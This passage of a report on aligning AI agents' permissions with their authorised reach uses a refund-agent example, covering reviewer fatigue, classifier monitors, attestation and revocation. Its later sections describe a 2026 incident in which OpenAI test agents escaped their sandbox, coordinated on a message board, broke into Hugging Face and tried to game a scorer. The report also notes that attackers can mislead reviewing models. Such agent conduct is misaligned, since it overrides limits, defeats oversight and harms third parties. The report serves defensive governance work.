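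In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic reviewer, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so these rates may understate how careful people are at work. The decline during long sessions is stronger evidence of fatigue, because both limitations applied to short sessions too.

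*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed agents' code approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. Growing trust could explain part of this, but declining effort is a better explanation, according to the study. Other users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), actions ran without a separate approval for each one. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

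One remedy is to have people approve a plan before the agent acts. NIST mentions such "flight plans", and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They evidently engage more with plans, although some may reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because it is dangerous.

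A plan needs limits that software can check. For example, a supervisor might approve refunds of up to £60 until Friday for kettles from one faulty batch. The agent could then settle 200 tickets after that one decision. An instruction such as "deal with the kettle recall" would leave the agent to decide whom to pay and how much.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action separately, some relied on a model to review the actions, and others set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

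The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than separate approvals did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved many of the requests. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. So the retailer can't rely on a supervisor to read carefully just because she receives fewer requests.

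### Who should decide

Fixed rules are inherently predictable, and persuasion can't change their result. A £50 limit applies equally to an honest customer and a fraudster with a moving story, and an engineer can test it before the agent starts. Silverlock argues that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, when it would be better to reduce what the agent can do and so leave less to judge. But a rule can't recognise a case nobody foresaw, and people often write rules that are too broad. Both Anthropic and OpenAI found users whose rules allowed any Python command, which in practice lets an agent run almost any code.

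A reviewing model can assess context that no rule anticipated. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's approach, which combines this kind of review with fixed rules. Fixed policies set a minimum level of security, and a "reasoning engine" uses information about the person, the data and recent activity to allow, deny or challenge an action. In the paper's example, an agent that is allowed to read sales reports tries to open a confidential strategy document. The user's and the agent's logins are valid, but the user's work assignment gives her no reason to need the document. She has to confirm that she intended the request and then get approval from the team that owns the data.

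*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) explains that Google kept the fixed policies because a fully dynamic system is hard to verify. It reports that early internal use improved the detection of access abuse, but gives no figures. Without error rates, readers can't tell how often the engine stops legitimate work or misses a harmful request. InfoQ (2026) adds that false positives, auditing and cost will be difficult for smaller security teams.

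OpenAI's Auto-review mode for coding agents keeps the sandbox and its limits the same, but a separate agent decides whether to approve requests to go outside them. Anthropic's auto mode, also for coding agents, sends tool calls to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent doing too much | 90.3% |
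| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads | 99.3% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | All categories of synthetic prompt injection | 90.2% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The dangerous commands from the tester study | 89% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 93% |

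The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the two products. It does support the claim that models don't tire, since Anthropic's classifier blocked the same share of commands however long the session was, and its 89% is far above the testers' 13.6%. Results may be much worse on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were file edits that never went through the classifier. The account is second-hand and the tasks were chosen to be difficult, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked about six percentage points more overreach than the reviewing model, but that gap is small given the study's uncertainty, and they had only 18 decisions to make.

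Neither company claims its reviewer guarantees safety. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions might write a request that looks harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The main argument for having a person make the second decision is that people can be held accountable. A supervisor can explain why she approved a refund, and the retailer can retrain her or withdraw her right to approve. Error rates don't measure how much this accountability is worth. But the evidence on fatigue weakens the argument, because a person can sign off on 400 requests a day without considering any of them.

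Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests. If a second has the same miss rate and its errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If it misses half of the requests that got past the first, 5% get through. Chen and colleagues' measure would count two parties in both cases. Auto-review is a Codex agent, so text that misleads the working agent may mislead the reviewer too.

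In Anthropic's study, the gain was small. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. A second reviewer is likely to add more if it uses different evidence. For example, Hossain and colleagues' monitor relies on recorded events and never reads the agent's explanation.

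For refunds, the evidence favours giving each kind of reviewer a different job. Fixed rules should decide which refunds need approval. A model can warn the supervisor about odd claims, such as three faulty kettles from one address, and hold up a payment. But only the supervisor should be able to release one, so that an attacker who fools the model still needs her approval.

### The refund agent with a second signature

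The retailer puts a refund service between the agent's refund tool and the payment provider, and only that service has the provider's credential. The service adds each new request to any earlier refunds on the order. If the total is £50 or less and the day's limit allows it, the service pays. If the total is between £50 and £500, the service refuses unless the request comes with a supervisor's signed approval for that exact refund.

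The supervisor signs with a security key on a page that none of the agent's tools can open. The service can check her signature but can't create one. If 15 of the day's 300 tickets need more than £50, she reads only those 15 requests.

The agent's reachable set R is still {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7}, so it still matches A. Outcome 4 now needs two parties, which raises the average number of parties per outcome from 1 to (5 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 6, or about 1.17.

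The service checks payments but not what the agent writes, so the agent could still email a customer promising her £200 before the supervisor has seen the request. The authority record forbids this, but so far the only chance to stop such an email is during the half hour it waits in the outbox.

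## Keeping permissions matched as tools, tasks and agents change

The refund agent's reachable set now matches its authorised set, but only in the configuration the retailer checked. Ordinary events can make the two sets differ again. A software update can add a function to the database tool. A token can keep working after the agent has closed the ticket it was issued for. The agent can start a helper and give it work. The head of customer service, who granted the authority, can leave the company.

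A new function or helper can enlarge R while A stays the same. When a task ends, or a manager loses the authority she delegated, A shrinks but R doesn't, as with the bankrupt broker who could still sell the Lego. Either way, the agent ends up with excess reach without anyone attacking the system or breaking a rule.

### Actions that only enlarge what an agent can do later

The approvals in the previous section apply to actions with an immediate effect, such as paying a refund. In *AI Space Physics*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that organisations should also decide whether to allow actions that change nothing outside the system yet but expand what it can do later. In their example, an agent installs a payment connector and attaches a credential for releasing software. The agent can now make payments and release software, but a record of its outside effects shows no change because it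 hasn't done either yet.

They describe this growth by defining reach within a limited number of steps. Let s be the present state of the system, including its tools, credentials and running agents. Let τ be a sequence of events that cross the system's boundary, such as sending a message, moving money or starting another agent. Then:

Reach_H(s) = {τ : |τ| ≤ H, and some permitted strategy π gives Pr(τ | s, π) > 0}

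Reach_H contains every sequence of at most H steps that has any chance of happening under some strategy the current policy permits. Suppose an agent can create a credential, use it to connect to a database, and then delete a record, each in one step. The deletion appears in Reach₃ but not Reach₂, so a reviewer who looked only two steps ahead would miss it.

This differs from R, which has no limit on the number of steps and includes actions that break a written rule if nothing blocks them. A company using Reach_H to look for excess reach should therefore count every strategy its controls don't block, whether or not a policy permits it.

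Romanchuk and Bondar call a change to the outside world a first-order effect and an expansion of future reach a second-order effect. One action can have both, as when an agent pays for a new service and connects to it. Reach can expand when tools, credentials, running agents or the links between them change. It can also expand when only the policy changes, for example if a new rule lets an agent write to outside addresses for the first time.

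An expansion of an agent's permissions needs approval because later checks may not review it. Once the payment connector is in place, each payment may look like normal use of an installed tool. The expansion is also easier to undo than the actions it allows. Removing the connector before anyone has used it reverses the whole change, but after a hundred payments the company would also have to try to recover the money. Romanchuk and Bondar require a decision and a permanent record before any expansion takes effect, with no way to bypass the component that decides.

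The obvious objection is that engineers change configurations all the time, and approving every change would wear out the reviewers. Their definition makes this worse, because it deliberately counts any change to the tools as an expansion, even the removal of one. They also describe what happens when reviewers can't keep up:

next week's backlog = max(0, this week's backlog + new changes − changes reviewed)

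If a company makes 12 changes a week that need review and its staff can review 10, the backlog reaches 52 after half a year, and a new change then waits more than five weeks. The company can hire more reviewers, make fewer changes, or let software approve changes that demonstrably leave R the same or smaller. The last option is probably the best place to start.

*AI Space Physics* offers a framework and reports no measurements. Its "laws" are conditions a system must meet to count as governable, not findings about real systems. Romanchuk and Bondar say that computing the full reach may be impractical, and that leaving one kind of outside effect off the list invalidates any claim of completeness.

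### Checking what is running before granting access

A rule that expansions need approval works only if someone notices them. Attestation can detect many automatically. The running system produces signed evidence of its software and configuration, and another system checks that evidence before granting access.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define the roles involved. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, though this one describes a general architecture and isn't itself a standard. For the refund agent, the process could work like this:

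1. The retailer approves a configuration and records a digest of each part. These digests are the reference values.
2. The agent's server, called the attester, starts up in layers. Each layer measures the next one before running it. The firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the harness and its settings.
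3. A token service sends the server a random number. The server signs the number together with its measurements, using a key held in its hardware. This signed statement is the evidence, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old one.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the reference values. It trusts the key because the hardware's manufacturer has vouched for it.
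5. The token service, called the relying party, receives the verifier's result. If everything matches, it issues credentials that last 15 minutes. If anything differs, it issues none.

RFC 9334 also allows a milder response to a mismatch, such as reduced access. The retailer could let a changed agent draft replies but not pay refunds.

In the steps above, the token service requests a new check each time, as an employer requests a background check. In the other main arrangement, the verifier gives its result to the attester, which can show it to several services like a passport. This would suit an agent that deals with many companies, but a service that accepts an old result may miss a recent change. The retailer has only one token service, so a new check each time is simple and safer.

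The retailer also has to choose what to measure. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks the model, the code of each approved tool and a digest of the system prompt, and refuses to run the agent if any of them has changed. The retailer should also measure the harness and the policy, because they contain the permission checks.

| Part | Why measure it | What a match doesn't establish |
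|---|---|---|
| Model version | A new model may behave differently with the same tools | How the approved model will handle the next ticket |
| Harness | It runs the permission checks and passes on credentials | Whether the approved code has flaws |
| Tool list, including each tool's functions and inputs | A new function can add outcomes to R | Whether a remote service has changed behind the same interface |
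| Policy and prompt | They contain the limits and instructions | Whether the limits are right |

Measuring only tool names would miss a new function in an existing tool. Measuring at start-up misses any program the agent later writes in its shell, so the sandbox still has to restrict what those programs can do. If another company runs the model, the retailer can't measure it and needs evidence from that company.

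Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the process using software that imitates a security chip. The verifier accepted recent evidence from an unchanged system and flagged a changed model measurement. It rejected old evidence that was resent, as well as a forged record of the agent's action attached to genuine evidence. The experiment shows that the messages and checks work together, but it provides little evidence about resistance to attack, because the chip was imitation and the "model" was only a stand-in value.

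Attestation can't show that an agent will behave well. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that protected hardware will run whatever code it is given, and that no attestation can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate. An unchanged refund agent can still follow hidden instructions in a ticket. Attestation also can't show that the approved configuration was right. If the retailer approved a tool that exports the customer table, the verifier will confirm that exactly this tool is running. Sokolov therefore judges separately whether the platform matches its approved state and whether someone authorised the action.

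A match can also cover less than people assume. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a design in which protected hardware proves that a particular safety filter ran when an agent produced a response. The developer loads the agent after the hardware has measured the filter, so the proof does not cover the agent.

Attestation is well established for devices and servers but at an early stage for whole agents. RFC 9334 gives examples such as checking a device before it joins a network, and Sokolov mentions Keylime, an existing system that continuously checks servers this way. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends the same architecture for an agent's software and model weights, but says its directory for looking up what an agent may do is a proposal. Sokolov adds that some deployments don't do the engineering work needed to measure the model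 version.

A company that runs its own servers can get much of the benefit without special hardware. A program outside the agent's sandbox can compare the digests, as long as the agent can't change the program or the reference values. Hardware is more useful when the company doesn't control the server, or when another firm needs evidence and has no reason to take the company's word.

### Authority that falls when evidence weakens

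A configuration can stay exactly the same while the reasons for trusting it disappear. Shajari deals with this by separating two levels of authority. The principal sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. Its effective authority is the part of that ceiling that current evidence supports:

usable evidence at time t = {e : e is valid at t, and e applies to the conditions at t}

effective authority at time t ≤ ceiling

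A valid test report can stop applying when conditions change. Suppose a company tests a trading agent in a calm market and lets it trade alone, but the market then becomes highly volatile. The report is still genuine and in date, but it no longer describes the conditions the agent faces. The company's policy might be to lower the agent's trading limit, require approval for each order or allow the agent only to recommend trades. If the market calms down, or someone tests the agent successfully in volatile conditions, the company can raise the agent's authority again, but never above the ceiling.

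The retailer might have tested the refund agent only on English tickets. When French tickets start to arrive, the ceiling for refunds without approval is still £50, but the agent's effective authority for those tickets could fall to zero until someone has tested it on them. In the meantime, a supervisor would have to approve each French refund.

Many changes shouldn't affect an agent's authority. If a trading account runs out of money, the agent can't place an order, but it still has permission to. Shajari's system first finds which evidence and rules a change could affect, then reassesses only those. The version number for the agent's authority increases only if that authority has changed.

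Shajari built a prototype for trading and tested it in scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced authority when evidence stopped applying, restored it when the evidence applied again, and ignored irrelevant changes. The tests show that the software follows its design in one field, but not that it prevents losses. Shajari also wrote both the design and the tests.

Recording which evidence depends on which conditions is the difficult part. If nobody has noted that the tests assumed English tickets, the arrival of French ones won't trigger any change in permissions. Shajari treats detecting such unlisted dependencies as an open research problem. It is still worth keeping a simple record, in which the retailer lists beside each test result the model version, the type of ticket and the authority that lapses if either changes.

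### Checking authority when the action takes effect

Lowering an agent's authority doesn't stop an action already in a queue unless something checks the action again before it runs. In another of Shajari's examples, a company authorises an order under version 41 of the agent's authority. While the order waits, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A program that treats the queued order as approved will submit it anyway, so the program has to compare version numbers just before submission to reject it.

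Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, argue that this gap between checking and acting is the central weakness of delegated authority. Their draft, published by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, concerns systems that work as their designers intended. They call it "ghost execution" when an agent acts with credentials that are still valid after their purpose has ended. An agent that loses authority halfway through a task continues until something stops it, whereas a person would usually stop unprompted.

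A token can't prevent ghost execution by itself, because it records only what the issuer allowed when issuing it. The system has to check permission as close as possible to the moment the action takes effect, though even then some gap remains. The table simplifies the options that Shajari lists.

| When the check happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When the request arrives | Authority changes while the request waits |
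| Just before calling another firm's system | Authority changes before that firm accepts the request |
| When the other firm accepts the request | The other firm's check may be weak or out of date |
| In the same database transaction as the change | Little, if the database also holds the current authority |

The check must also confirm that the authorisation was issued for the request it accompanies. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployment that signed the authorisation and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid authorisation, and the engineers fixed this by using one signature for both.

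*From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on agents that contribute to shared work, like a configuration file. The finished file may pass every functional test even though an administrator has revoked one contributor's permission. The paper's system publishes the file only if each contributor still has permission, the file is the exact version that someone approved, and nobody has used the approval before. It makes these checks and publishes the file in one transaction.

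In 24 live runs, the researchers changed someone's permissions while an agent was working. The checks blocked publication in all 12 runs where the change affected the work and allowed it in all 12 where the change was unrelated. The unrelated cases matter because a system that blocked everything would have passed the other half of the test.

They then removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version on 120 prepared cases, of which 60 were legitimate.

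| What they removed | Unsafe effects | Legitimate cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 of 60 |
| The link between the work and the exact attempt that produced it | 12 | 60 of 60 |
| The record of whether permission had been continuous | 6 | 60 of 60 |
| Marking each approval as used | 12 | 48 of 60 |
| The handling of late or duplicate reports | 6 | 48 of 60 |
| Finding out whether a change had gone through after a lost reply | 0 | 54 of 60 |

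An administrator may revoke an agent's permission after the agent writes a change, then restore it before the change is published. A system that checks only whether the agent has permission now would publish the change. But the administrator may have revoked permission because someone had taken control of the agent, and restoring it for new work doesn't approve the agent's earlier work. To keep a record of continuous permission, Li and colleagues number each grant, so work done under grant 3 can't pass as work done under grant 4.

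The researchers also tested whether telling a model about current permissions would be enough. In one experiment, models received the same facts either as raw records or in a structured format. DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed unauthorised publication in all eight cases with raw records and in none with the structured format, although it mostly failed to give a clear decision in the structured format. GPT-5.4 Nano did worse with the structured format, proposing unauthorised publication in six of eight cases instead of one. A fixed check applied after the structured-format proposals blocked all six unsafe ones and carried out all 12 eligible ones.

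These experiments are stronger evidence for checking authority at the moment of effect than for this particular system, because two other designs with a complete set of checks also handled all 120 cases correctly. The researchers chose the failures in advance, and the receiving systems checked authority themselves. A payment provider may not offer such a check. The retailer's refund service can check just before it calls the provider, but a supervisor might withdraw authority a moment later. That gap is tolerable for refunds, which staff can cancel until they settle that evening, but it would be harder to accept for a message or a disclosure.

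### Rules for helpers, expiry, revocation and review

When an agent starts a helper, the helper should receive its own credential, with only the authority its task needs and never more than the agent holds. This doesn't happen automatically, as Chen and colleagues found that a helper in Codex had the same reach as the agent that started it. The credential should expire no later than the agent's own. It should record which agent issued it and for which task, so that someone can later trace the helper's actions back to the person who granted the authority.

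Bucci and colleagues argue that banning delegation backfires, because an agent that can't pass on a narrow permission may share its own credential instead. A helper that only needs to read one order to check a receipt could then also pay refunds. It is better to allow delegation and enforce narrower permissions at every step.

Narrow permissions granted by different agents can together let a helper agent leak data, so the service that issues credentials should consider everything the helper already holds. It should also attest each helper separately. The simulated system in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks the agent it starts but doesn't repeat the check for agents that a request reaches later, so one of those could be running altered tools.

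A token should expire when its task ends, as well as after a set time. Automatic renewal can keep a token alive long after its purpose has ended, and Bucci and colleagues stress that renewing a credential doesn't authorise the task again. The retailer's token service should renew a token only if the ticket is still open. A short lifetime also limits the harm when someone forgets to revoke a token. If a service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, an agent with a one-hour token can continue for up to an hour after revocation, compared with at most 15 minutes for a 15-minute token. However, a 15-minute token needs 40 renewals in a ten-hour day, and the agent has to stop if the verifier is unavailable.

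Revocation should apply to the agent, its helpers and any queued actions. Some actions will always be in progress when authority is revoked, but each service can require current authority before completing them. If a service can't check whether authority still holds, it should normally refuse. Bucci and colleagues accept exceptions for emergencies and for systems where stopping is more dangerous than continuing, if someone has justified the exception in advance. For example, an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation might need to continue, whereas a refund can wait.

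The person who granted the authority can change too. Bucci and colleagues want systems to check whether that person can still take responsibility for the agent's actions, and they distinguish a short absence from impairment, unresponsiveness and permanent incapacity. They focus mainly on individuals, such as an older person whose agent manages her affairs, but a company faces a similar problem when a manager leaves. While the head of customer service is on holiday, the existing grant can continue, but nobody should widen it on her behalf. When she leaves the company, her successor should confirm the grant within a fixed period, or it should end. If the finance director withdraws the authority he delegated to her post, the agent's authority must end too.

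The threat model is a draft based mainly on argument, with few documented cases and no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often these failures happen. The rules are still reasonable, because most of them are a small burden compared with having an agent that nobody is responsible for.

Periodic review is necessary because some changes trigger no alarm. A remote service may start accepting a new kind of request without any change to the retailer's tool list, or a permission may go unused for months. At each review, someone should work out R again and compare it with the authority record. Reviewing only the list of changes would miss any that nobody recorded.

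For the refund agent, the retailer settles on these terms:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Helpers | Read access to the open ticket's order only, for five minutes. Helpers can't start others |
| Expiry | Tokens last 15 minutes and end when the ticket closes |
| Revocation | Any supervisor can revoke. The refund service checks current authority before every payment |
| Departure | A new head of customer service has 14 days to confirm the grant |
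| Review | After any change to the measured configuration, and before the authority record expires on 31 January 2027 |

### An update to the database tool

One night, the supplier of the retailer's database software releases an update that adds a bulk-edit function to the agent's database tool. The function finds every row that matches a search, shows a preview, then changes or deletes those rows. The update installs automatically and restarts the harness.

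The harness keeps its tokens only in memory, so the restart destroys them. If they had survived, the agent could have used the new function until the old token expired. When the harness requests new credentials, the digest of the tool list doesn't match the approved value, so the token service denies the request, alerts the engineer on call, and sends new tickets to the clerks' queue.

The engineer might think the update is harmless, because the agent's database login permits only reading. A reviewer works out R for each possible configuration before anyone approves it:

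| Configuration | R | Excess reach, R − A |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the tool | {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7} | None |
| Update, with the read-only login | {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9} | {9} |
| Update, with a login that can write | {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11} | {9, 10, 11} |

Even with the read-only login, the preview can show the agent every customer's details. An attacker with an open ticket could then persuade the agent to email him those details, which would be an export of the customer table (outcome 9). Someone may later grant the agent the write login to clear the error messages that bulk edit produces. The agent could then delete orders (10) and change the refund limits (11).

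The reviewer can decide which configuration the token service accepts, but she can't authorise outcomes 9, 10 and 11, which the authority record forbids. She asks the engineers to disable the new function, checks that the agent can't switch it back on, and approves the digest of the resulting tool list. If this takes several days, the retailer can reinstall the old version, which still matches its approved value. But if the update also repaired a security flaw, the clerks handle the tickets instead until the review is finished.

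## Testing the match, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

So far, the retailer has worked out R from its inventory and from what its engineers believe each control does. A forgotten login or a fault in the refund service would make R wrong without anyone noticing. Before the agent handles real tickets, someone who didn't build the controls should try to produce each outcome.

The tests need a copy of the system with invented customers, a test account at the payment provider and mailboxes that the retailer owns. On the live system, a successful attempt at outcome 9 would be a data breach.

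### Five tests

An assessor can run the tests in this order:

1. Attempt every unauthorised outcome by every listed route.
2. Attempt every authorised outcome.
3. Run each recovery action and time it.
4. Revoke the agent's access and time the effect.
5. Repeat the tests after each change.

The refund agent can act through its four tools, its shell or a helper, which makes six routes. Outcomes 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have to fail, and so does outcome 4 without a supervisor's approval. Trying each of these seven by each route takes 42 attempts. Those attempts alone would have missed one of the original routes to outcome 9, which combined the database and email tools. Trying every pair of routes as well adds 7 × 15 = 105 attempts. Many of the pairs make no sense, but a script can run all 147 attempts overnight.

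The script should call the tools directly. If a tester asks the agent to email every customer and the agent declines, the tester doesn't know whether the email tool would have sent the message. Testing through the agent can also easily miss rare behaviour. If the agent would attempt a mass email on one ticket in 10,000, a trial of 100 tickets has a 99% chance of showing no attempts, but at 300 tickets a day the retailer could expect about 11 a year.

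Letting an agent attack the copy is still worthwhile, because it may find a route missing from the inventory. In guidance published in October 2026, three US agencies recommend using both people and AI systems to test controls before deployment. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies would use AI attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

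The tester has to check at the receiving end whether the message arrived, because a tool can return an error after sending it. The retailer can also add a canary, or decoy, to the customer table. This is an invented customer who never opens a ticket and whose address appears nowhere else. If a message reaches that address, somebody has taken data from the table.

In the second test, the agent works through ordinary tickets that together need all six authorised outcomes, including a £200 refund that a supervisor approves. Any failure to produce one of these outcomes counts as a shortfall.

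The staff who would be on duty should run the recovery test, not the engineer who wrote the procedure. A clerk cancels a test refund and reinstates a cancelled order, and an administrator restores the nightly backup. Timing matters most for refunds. If settlement is an hour away and the clerk needs 90 minutes to find the right login, the clerk will be too late to cancel the refund.

To test revocation, a supervisor withdraws the agent's authority in the middle of a task, while a helper is running and an email is waiting in the outbox. The testers keep trying each route and note when it last has an effect:

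time to revoke = the longest delay, over all routes, between the revocation and the last effect

Invented results for the refund agent show why the slowest route matters:

| Route | Last effect after revocation |
|---|---|
| Refund service | None, because it refuses the next payment |
| Helper | 5 minutes, when its access expires |
| Order-database and cancellation tools | 15 minutes, when the agent's token expires |
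| Email outbox | 29 minutes, when it sends an email that was already waiting |

Payments stop immediately, but the time to revoke is 29 minutes. It falls to 15 minutes if engineers make the outbox check the agent's current authority before sending.

Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop similarly thought that isolating one computer might not stop an agent that works through several connected services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas needing more attention. Participants also warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An organisation that measures only how quickly its software cuts off access should therefore add the time a person takes to notice the problem and decide what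 to do.

After a change, the testers should rerun the full set of tests, because testing only the changed tool could miss a new route that combines it with another tool.

### The refund agent before and after

Four measures cover most of what the assessor needs: excess, shortfall, the number of final outcomes the agent can cause without anyone else's agreement, and time to revoke. The table also gives the two measures adapted earlier from AuthorityLens.

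| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable outcomes | 10 | 6 |
| Excess | 5 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 1 | 0 |
| Final outcomes the agent can cause alone | 4 (outcomes 7, 8, 9 and 10) | 1 (outcome 7) |
| Time to revoke | No limit | 15 minutes |
| Share of the list reachable | 10/12, or 0.83 | 6/12, or 0.50 |
| Parties per reachable outcome | 1.00 | 7/6, or about 1.17 |

Previously, revoking the agent's access could have taken any length of time, because the agent could have issued itself new credentials while it still had the shared token. The only remaining action that can't be undone is emailing the customer on the ticket.

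The excess of zero counts only the twelve listed outcomes. The agent can still email a customer a promise that its authority record forbids, but the list doesn't include this. If the retailer adds it as outcome 13, the final configuration, though unchanged, has seven reachable outcomes and an excess of one, and the agent can cause two final outcomes on its own. An assessor should ask people from customer service, finance and law what they would mind happening, rather than rely on the engineers' list.

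### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's authorised task was to exploit a given piece of software in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its products have because it was measuring what its models could do. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

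That service let the agents reach far more than OpenAI intended. They all shared it, and it had its own internet connection. Through it they could leave messages for one another, contact outside websites and find credentials that people had exposed online, including some that were valid at Hugging Face.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one of its server clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents took part even though they had noted that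 the attack was outside their task.

Responders contained much of the damage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in the package service and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster. But agents had copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets. Nobody can recall copies that strangers may have made, so the disclosure counts as final on the scale used for the refund agent.

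Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. They used AI agents, which they call often unreliable, for much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their counts are approximate, but the message total comes from a copy of the board.

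The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test. Most had already found the hidden string by cheating but believed the scorer would check how they got it. It didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing.

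### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had several earlier signs that the agents were reaching more than it intended:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
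| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July, 23 days after the first security alert. Detection worked on 27 June, but the decision that followed was wrong. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change is sensible because staff no longer need proof of danger before they can stop a run.

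The rebuild in early July shows why a retest has to check whether an agent can reach the internet at all, not just whether the known routes are closed. According to OpenAI's technical report, three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, so someone who checked only the repaired flaw would have concluded that the repair worked. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July an agent reached the internet again by another route.

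Revocation was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running a different model found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had shut down all known work with the main model's family by 23 July, but found and stopped another version on 29 July. A revocation test should therefore include a search for every running copy of the agent and for anything it has stored elsewhere.

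### When the authorised task is impossible

The July incident also gives a safety reason to test authorised outcomes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible as specified.

In the report's terms, those agents had a shortfall, and they searched for other routes until they found excess reach. Marino and colleagues cite the incident as a case of agents combining permitted steps to get past the limits their designers intended. They also warn that agents may fail without the access their tasks require. At OpenAI, this lack of access seems to have contributed to the agents getting past their limits. In an earlier case on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online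 files but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed.

This evidence doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the message board, and hard tasks may have given them more time to find it. Still, giving an agent an acceptable way to stop takes little work. The refund agent can pass a ticket to a supervisor when nothing in its authority record fits. The testers should include tickets it can't settle to check that it does this.

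### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

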